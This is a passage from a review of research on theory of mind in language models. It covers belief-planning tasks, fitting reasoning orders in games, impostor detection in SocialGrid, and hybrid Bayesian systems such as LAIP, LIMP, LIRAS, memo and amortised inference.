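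Slater and colleagues reverse a classic test in which Sally puts a ball away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the participant says where Sally will look. In their task, the participant must cause someone to hold a particular belief. If the goal is for Olivia to think the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, the participant can send her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and then move the machine to the lobby. Harder goals concern what one person believes about another's belief, or combine up to three such conditions that must all hold at the end.

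The study used 120 goals in five settings, such as a hotel and a military base, making 600 tasks in total. Forty people attempted 15 each by clicking and dragging. Six language models attempted the same tasks by issuing commands. The models also took a version in which they read a story and answered questions about who believed what.

These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

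| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the human participants, who scored between it and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The participants had passed two simple screening tasks, so they could use the interface.

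Four of the models answered questions about equally well, but their performance differed greatly when they had to act. A test made up only of questions would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5. Planning for someone's beliefs evidently requires something besides being able to report them, such as keeping several conditions true at once.

GPT-5's failures on the two versions overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. Of the 440 tasks, it failed 102 as questions and 90 as actions. If the failures were unrelated, it would have failed about 21 tasks in both versions, and it actually failed 28. If both versions relied on a single ability to track beliefs, the overlap should have been larger.

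Slater and colleagues also found GPT-5 less consistent than people across settings and suggest that its performance may not reflect one general ability, but the evidence for this is thin. On false-belief tasks, the variance of GPT-5's pass rates across the five settings was 0.0017, compared with 0.0005 for people. But each of GPT-5's rates comes from only 88 tasks. If it had the same 80% chance of passing in every setting, luck alone would produce a variance of about 0.0018. When the researchers analysed all the models together, the setting made a modest difference, with the hotel somewhat easier than average and the wedding reception harder.

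They add that success in the task doesn't rule out shortcuts. The task also differs from Carol's problem. Olivia's beliefs follow from what she has witnessed, and she never asks why somebody sent her to the kitchen. David has to infer what Carol wants from the way she walks, so Carol has to plan for an inverse planner. GPT-5 can arrange what people see well enough to control what they believe, which is a good part of Carol's job, but the experiment did not test whether it can plan for an observer who infers goals from actions.

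### Fitting orders to language models

A more direct way to update the order-0 verdict is to fit models of different orders to a system's choices and see which fits best. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, using two economic games to test 2,099 separate runs of language models and 251 people.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee gains by anticipating the employer, who was a program that anticipated the employee in turn. The researchers compared three accounts of each group's choices over 150 rounds:

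- **Zero-order:** the player repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the opponent.
- **First-order:** the player predicts the opponent from the opponent's past choices.
- **Second-order:** the player also allows for how their own choices will change what the opponent does.

(These orders belong to games and match the orders of the chain only loosely.)

The second-order account best fitted both people and GPT-5. GPT-5 had no special prompting and earned about as much as people did. With an ordinary prompt, the zero-order account best fitted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's model. When the models were prompted to predict the employer's move first, the best fit became second-order for GPT-4.1 and first-order for DeepSeek's model.

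If changing the prompt can move the same model from zero-order to second-order, then an order describes how a system behaves under particular instructions, and a general conclusion about "GPT models" is unreliable. But part of the shift comes from the procedure. With the special prompt, the model's prediction determined its move, so its choices had to depend on some forecast of the opponent, even a poor one. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the employer's move significantly worse than chance, yet the second-order account still fitted its choices best.

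The zero-order labels are doubtful as well. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 worked in only 5% of rounds and DeepSeek's model in 1%. When Sohail and colleagues simulated the zero-order account that had won the comparison, it worked in 59% and 66% of rounds, respectively. The account fit better than the others but still poorly described models that had more or less stuck to one choice. The label "zero-order" can easily end up covering any behavior that the other accounts don't fit.

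The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. The moves were labelled with neutral letters because language models have biases about the words "rock" and "paper". GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, while GPT-5 improved. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 mostly played one level above each opponent, while people did so reliably only against the simplest.

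GPT-5 had one advantage over the human participants, because each of its runs met a single opponent for 40 rounds and the researchers joined three runs to make one "participant", whereas each person faced all three opponents in succession and had to notice that the old approach no longer worked. Also, as in the Mod game, a player who had only spotted a pattern in a program's moves could look like a deep reasoner. Still, a reader judging only by these fits would not place GPT-5 at order 0.

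### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised what characters in stories knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A single overall score would hide this gap. The test used three kinds of question. For a story in which a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has gone sour inside, one question would ask whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, another what the shopper will do next, and a third whether that behaviour was reasonable.

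Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would average 50%. The model scored 28.9%, which means it usually chose the wrong answer. It may have been predicting what someone who knew everything in the story would do, even though it correctly identified what the character didn't know when asked directly.

Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour questions to 63.2%. Adding a little training on a related question and its answer raised this to 69.7%. So the model could use the belief much of the time once the prompt included it. Wagner and colleagues separate two steps that fit this result: deciding whether, and how deeply, to consider another mind, and then drawing the right conclusion. They argue that most tests measure only the second step because the wording of a question reveals the answer to the first. When they asked GPT-4o what depth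 of reasoning the questions in two standard tests required, its answers were nearly perfect. The question about the shopper's behaviour doesn't mention what the shopper knows, and Llama seems to have gone wrong at the first step.

Worked examples had the same side effect as in the food-truck task. They raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues also warn that a model's recovery after help doesn't prove it had the knowledge all along. They tested models of roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about GPT-5 or its successors.

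A wrong answer on a test of social reasoning may not mean that a model reasons badly about beliefs. Researchers often alter a familiar test slightly to see whether a model has merely memorised it. In one altered test, a mislabelled bag is made transparent so that a person looking at it can see what is inside. Several language models still answered as if the label would fool the person. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes work that traces many such errors to gaps in what the models know about the physical world, rather than to the use of a shortcut. A system that has only read about transparent bags may not realise that people can see through them, though its reasoning about how seeing the contents affects beliefs could be sound.

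The same doubt applies to GPT-4's performance on the grid. *SocialGrid* (2026), a later study by Shindo, Lin and colleagues, was designed to remove it. The study put language models in a grid of rooms as crew members with jobs to do, among impostors who sabotage the work. The crew members never talk, and they vote on who the impostors are based on what they have seen the others do. The task is similar to Alice's, except that it includes actors who don't want the observer to succeed. Because the models navigated poorly, the researchers gave them an aid that suggested each move.

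With the aid, the models reached and finished many more of their jobs, but they still identified impostors only 29.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random votes. Bigger models were not consistently better: one with 30 billion parameters finished second in the league, ahead of two with 70 billion. Shindo and colleagues report that the models relied on shallow cues, such as a single suspicious moment, instead of adding up evidence over time, as an observer at the window does with Bayes' rule. All the models were open-weight and had at most 120 billion parameters, so GPT-5 might well have done better. An impostor is also harder to read than Bob, because an actor who hides a goal is planning for the observer. The human detectives in the snack-theft experiment were unsure about deceptive suspects too.

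## Can explicit inference and learned systems be combined?

An explicit model of David is easy to inspect but laborious to write and slow to run. Someone must list the lunches Carol might want and the moves she can make, and the program has to plan a walk for every lunch. A trained network needs neither the lists nor the planning, but its answers may depend on shortcuts. So researchers have tried using learned systems for some parts of the calculation and explicit inference for the rest.

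### What exact inference costs

The restaurant-route task conceals most of the computation that recursive inference can require. With four ready-made routes and two restaurants, each order of reasoning involves calculating eight numbers, so order 10 adds no more work than order 1. But if Carol could take any sequence of eight moves in four directions, there would be 65,536 routes, and each order would require a number for every route to each restaurant.

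Planning step by step avoids listing whole routes, but it takes much more computation when one person's reasoning is modeled inside another's. Suppose a planner rates four moves from each of 25 squares and needs ten passes for the ratings to settle, for a total of 1,000 ratings per plan. An observer who considers ten possible goals needs ten plans. If the observer is instead watching Bob, who is inferring which of ten things Alice wants, each of ten hypotheses about Bob requires ten plans for Alice. If both people's positions matter, the planner must also consider 625 combinations of squares instead of 25.

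| Nested inferences | Plans | Ratings if one person's position matters | Ratings if two people's positions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 million | 25 million |

A program can save work by storing plans for reuse, but this helps less when each imagined person has different beliefs. When Chandra and colleagues animated the robot and the cheese, their program planned separately for each of 30 hypotheses, and even a short scene took up to two minutes on a server with 44 processors.

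*Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* (Malik and Isik, 2023) compared an inverse planner with a much faster network. People watched 500 animations of two shapes moving among objects and walls, and judged whether each pair was friendly, neutral or adversarial. The network, SocialGNN, represents each frame as a graph. Every shape or object is a node with a position, speed and size, and a link joins any two that touch. The network combines the frames and picks one of the three labels. The inverse planner, SIMPLE, proposes goals for the shapes, simulates how they would then move, and compares the simulation with the animation.

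SIMPLE needed thousands of times as much computing power as the network, measured by running time and memory. The network was still more accurate on the 400 standard animations, even though Malik and Isik tested it only on ones it had not trained on. SIMPLE was more accurate only on the other 100, which had new layouts and goals, unlike those in the network's training. The network was also trained on people's judgments, an advantage SIMPLE did not have. Since the task was to label relationships, we can't infer from this result how well a fast network would rank Bob's food trucks.

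Each model also explained part of the pattern in people's judgments that the other missed. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* later compared both models with brain activity. The researchers expected the network to match regions for social perception and the planner to match regions for reasoning about minds, but both models explained activity in both kinds of region. People may well combine the two methods, and SIMPLE does so to some extent, because a trained network shortlists its hypotheses before the simulation starts.

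### Language models that supply the likelihoods

A language model can suggest what somebody might want without a researcher having to list the options, and it can estimate how a person who wanted it would act. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham use a language model for both tasks, then apply Bayes' rule to weigh the possibilities. Their method, LAIP, has four steps.

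1. The language model lists hypotheses about the walker's tastes, and each one gets a prior probability.
2. The prompt describes where the walker is and what is visible from there. For one hypothesis at a time, the language model estimates how likely each possible move would be.
3. Ordinary code scales these estimates so that they add up to one, and applies Bayes' rule to the move the walker actually made.
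4. The posteriors become the priors for the next move.

In the first test, a walker passes an open Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and returns to eat at the Chinese one. A Mexican restaurant is also open. As with the student and the food trucks, the best explanation is that the walker likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

The right hypothesis was one of 20, so it started at 5%. With LAIP, GPT-4o raised it to 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave that hypothesis only 1.2%, and with a single prompt for step-by-step reasoning it gave 11.9%. When the Japanese restaurant was open but the walker still turned back, LAIP lowered the same hypothesis to 0.3%.

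Gelpí and colleagues then tested seven language models on ten paths and compared their answers with those of a hand-written Bayesian model. With GPT-4o, LAIP's answers correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.94, while direct prompting produced no significant correlation for any of the language models. Doing the final arithmetic in code made no difference for GPT-4o but clearly helped two weaker models, Mixtral and Gemma 2. No people took this test, so the 0.94 measures agreement only with the Bayesian model.

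LAIP can also handle actions that nobody listed in advance. In another test, a simulated coworker ate four meals, but illness or a lack of options determined three of them. For each meal, GPT-4o proposed six possible actions, and the program measured how closely her actual choice resembled each one. LAIP assigned 37.1% probability to two of her real preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 4.7% for direct prompting. Direct prompting mostly inferred that she liked plain or comforting food, because it gave little weight to why she had eaten it.

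*AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of what to model, because a question may depend on a person's beliefs or only on their goal, and some moments in a story may be irrelevant. The program proposes a model of the person, runs inverse planning with it, revises the model based on the question and the result, and repeats.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to two people who reason about each other. Its test has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 simulated household scenes, each told partly in text and partly on video. In one scene, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in a cabinet, and he finds nothing there. Test-takers must judge whether she was trying to help him, assuming she knew what was inside.

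Their planner, LIMP, first has a vision model list the actions on the video. GPT-4o combines these with the text and fills in gaps, such as what somebody took from the fridge. It then turns each answer option into a hypothesis *H* with three parts: what the person believes about the scene, whether they want to help, hinder or ignore the other person, and what they think the other person wants. Finally, it estimates how likely each action *a* and utterance *u* would be if that hypothesis were true:

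$$P(H \mid \text{actions, utterances}) \propto P(H) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid \text{past}, H)\; \pi(u_t \mid \text{past}, H)$$

In Shi and colleagues' example, a man puts a potato in the fridge, and someone asks him where it is. He answers truthfully and walks toward a table. Assuming he wants to hinder the other person, GPT-4o gives the walk a probability of 0.99 and the truthful answer a probability of 0.01. If it gave the truthful answer a probability of 0.9 assuming he wanted to help, the answer would favour helping over hindering by 90 to 1.

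LIMP answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o alone, 56.4% for the best other system and 93.5% for people. Better perception alone can't explain the improvement, because GPT-4o reached only 53.2% when the researchers gave it the correct list of actions. Shi and colleagues think language models are better at producing a lie for somebody who wants to mislead than at recognising one. Inverse planning uses the ability to produce lies to help recognise them.

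LIMP includes what both people have said and done in the prompt and relies on GPT-4o to take it into account, rather than calculating the beliefs about beliefs that make recursion computationally demanding. This saves a great deal of work, but nobody can inspect that part of the reasoning as they could inspect a table of David's beliefs.

### Language models that write the model

Researchers can have a language model describe the situation once and let a planner calculate the likelihoods, instead of asking the language model for each one. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, by Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), applies this method to written descriptions of a game show. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, by Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), describes a later system called LIRAS that also works with pictures.

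For the food trucks, LIRAS starts with the instructions that human participants read, a list of possible moves, and the grid size. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turns these into a program that specifies the objects and what each move does. It then writes a model of the student that covers which trucks he might prefer, what he might believe at the start, and what he can see from each square. Finally, it reads the pictures one grid square at a time, and the program works out the student's moves from what changes from one picture to the next.

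The rest is Bayesian inverse planning, with an engine that extends the one in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020).

Ying and colleagues compared the answers with people's average ratings from the 2017 food-truck experiment. They also used an older experiment in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of ground to collect packages. People judge how tiring each kind of ground is and how much the astronaut values each package. The table gives the correlations.

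| System | Student's beliefs | Student's desires | Value of packages | Cost of ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Same written model, but Gemini does the inference | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

In the second row, Gemini had the same description of the scene as the planner and still could not draw human-like conclusions from it, so its main difficulty was inference, not just reading the pictures. LIRAS did about as well as the hand-written model of Baker and colleagues on beliefs and worse on desires (0.75 against 0.91), although it also had to handle the five irrational paths that the earlier analysis left out.

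Maze puzzles tested whether the systems would respond to a change in the rules. In one maze, a player walks up and then turns right. If each key opens only one door, people think the player most likely wants gem B. If keys are reusable, people rate gem A as about equally likely, because one blue key now opens both blue doors on the way to gem A. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while the other systems generally still favoured B.

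Across all the puzzles with reusable keys, LIRAS's judgments correlated with people's at 0.75, and o3's at 0.52. But o3 did slightly better than LIRAS on two of the other four sets, including the one in which two players cooperate. The language models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so explicit inference may add less to current models.

### A programming language for other minds

A program about people can contain a special kind of mistake, such as letting someone act on a fact they don't know. Memo is a small programming language for models of people who reason about each other, and it has rules against such mistakes. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, illustrate it with Zoe, who is trying to meet Ali at a bar. Here is a version in which David hopes to run into Carol at lunch on two days but doesn't know her tastes:

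```
David: thinks[
  Carol: chooses(t in Tastes, wpp=1),
  Carol: chooses(p in Places, wpp=exp(liking(t, p) - walk(p)))
]
David: chooses(p in Places, wpp=exp(E[10 if p == Carol.p else 0]))
David: observes Carol.p is David.p

David: thinks[
  Carol: chooses(q in Places, wpp=exp(liking(t, q) - walk(q)))
]
David: chooses(q in Places, wpp=exp(E[10 if q == Carol.q else 0]))
```

The first block is David's model of Carol. Her taste *t* is equally likely to be any of the possible tastes, and she picks a place by how much she likes it minus the effort of walking there. "wpp" stands for "with probability proportional to", so her choice is softmax. David then picks a place. Meeting Carol is worth 10 to him, and *E* averages over what he doesn't know about where she will be. The "observes" line records that they meet, and the program uses Bayes' rule to update his beliefs about her taste, which he then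 uses on the second day.

Suppose Carol prefers either burgers or coffee. Lunch at the place she prefers is worth 2 to her, and lunch at the other is worth nothing. Only the burger restaurant requires a walk, which reduces the value of going there by 1. On the first day, David goes to the café about 90% of the time. If he goes to the burger restaurant and meets her there, he becomes 94% sure that she prefers burgers, and he goes back the next day with probability 98%. A programmer can make Carol anticipate any of this by putting David's reasoning inside a "Carol: thinks" block, and such blocks can nest to any depth.

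If the programmer leaves out the *E*, David's choice depends directly on where Carol is, which he has no way of knowing. Memo rejects the program. When Chandra and colleagues wrote a similar model in WebPPL, a general language for probabilistic programs, it ran without an error and predicted that the two people would almost certainly meet. WebPPL has no built-in way to mark which person makes a choice and which is only uncertain about it.

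In September 2026, Chandra and colleagues proposed that a person's theory of mind is like a programming language such as memo. A Bayesian model describes one situation, such as a student looking for lunch, but a theory of mind has to apply to any number of people, reasoning about each other to any depth. A language can do this because a few commands combine into an unlimited number of programs, while its rules exclude programs that make no sense as descriptions of minds. A different theory of mind would be a different language, so a version of memo that cannot express false beliefs might represent a three-year-old's theory of mind.

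The proposal lets us say exactly what a child gains by learning to represent false beliefs. But memo contains no facts about restaurants or walls, so a person would still need a way to decide which program fits the scene. Language models do something similar in LIRAS, though LIRAS doesn't use memo.

### Networks that choose what to check

If the only problem is that there are too many hypotheses, a network can learn which ones are worth checking. This is called amortised inference. Training the network takes a lot of computing time, but it is done once and makes each later inference faster. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, use it for an observer who watches two people, one of whom is inferring what the other wants.

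In Jha and colleagues' main test, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, and Bob wants to help or hinder her without knowing which two. There are 45 possible pairs of blocks and two attitudes for Bob, so an exact observer has to consider 90 combinations. Jha and colleagues train the networks one level at a time. They first simulate Alice alone and train a network to guess her goal from her moves. They then simulate Bob interacting with her to produce training data for the next level.

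During a test, the network proposes a few goals for Alice, and the explicit model checks how well each one explains the behaviour. Each proposal *h* gets the weight

$$w(h) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour}, h)}{q(h \mid \text{behaviour})}$$

where *q* is the probability that the network proposes *h*. Dividing by *q* stops the network's preferences from counting as evidence. Suppose it proposes one pair of blocks 40% of the time and another 10%, and both explain the behaviour equally well. In ten proposals, the first pair appears about four times with a relative weight of 2.5, and the second once with a weight of 10. Both totals are 10, so neither pair has an advantage.

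The method was about as accurate as exact inference while using only 6 of the 90 combinations. The network's best guess about Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing, but the explicit model could reject bad proposals. Choosing proposals at random gave much worse results, as did training a network to predict Bob's attitude directly.

The method also predicted the next move of cars at a simulated junction, where it needed 9 of 72 combinations. A driver at this junction sometimes honks because another driver seems not to have noticed a car. A network trained to predict moves directly never got these honks right. The combined method still outperformed that network when Jha and colleagues added a fourth car or an inattentive driver.

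Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise saved time on their word-spelling task by checking only a few proposals. With 20 proposals at a time, their program processed each new move in less than half a second, whereas tracking every possible word was too slow for many uses.

Jha and colleagues still had to write the explicit model, including its goals and planner, and they produced all the training and test behaviour with their own simulated agents. The networks approximated that model well, but the study didn't test whether the model describes people, and it went no further than two levels of inference.

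### When the language model is wrong

One objection to using language models in this way is that correct arithmetic doesn't fix wrong likelihoods. If a model slightly favors the wrong goal at every step, the errors can add up to a confident mistake. Suppose each of Carol's five steps is really twice as likely if she wants a burger as if she wants coffee. Starting from equal priors, David should end up 97% sure that she wants a burger. If a language model instead rates each step as 1.2 times as likely if she wants coffee, the same calculation leaves him 71% sure that she wants coffee.

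LAIP provides good evidence that the likelihoods matter. In its test of seven language models, the hypotheses were the same and ordinary code did the arithmetic, so differences between the models had to come from their likelihoods. The correlation with the hand-written model was 0.94 for GPT-4o but as low as 0.546 for another language model.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching for things in an apartment. With GPT-4, it answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly. GPT-4 alone answered 34.0%, and people 74.0%. But the improvement was very uneven:

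| Searcher's belief | GPT-4 alone | LAIP with GPT-4 | BIP-ALM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 42.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Updated during the search | 2.7% | 80.4% | 30.7% | 65.0% |

BIP-ALM is an earlier system that combines a symbolic planner with a language model trained for this kind of task. Explicit inference almost eliminated one of GPT-4's weaknesses and hardly changed the other. The low score on false beliefs could come from inaccurate likelihoods or from a poor list of hypotheses. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, and applying Bayes' rule can't add hypotheses missing from the list.

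Errors can also enter before the inference starts. LIMP's vision model sometimes mislabels opening and closing the fridge as taking something from it, which leads LIMP to infer the wrong goal. Despite inheriting some errors, LIMP and LAIP both did much better overall than the language models inside them did alone.

The damage from an error in the learned part depends on what that part is used for. When Jha's network makes a bad proposal, the explicit model gives it a low weight, so the error wastes only a little time unless the network never proposes the right answer. LAIP has no such check because it uses the language model's estimate as the likelihood.

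LIRAS is somewhere in between. A mistake in the program Gemini writes affects every inference about the scene, but a reader can find it by reading the code. Ying and colleagues had LIRAS check Gemini's code and request new versions until one ran to the end. This catches code that crashes, but not code that runs with a wall in the wrong place. Memo's rules wouldn't catch the misplaced wall either, because the mistake is about the campus and not about anybody's mind.
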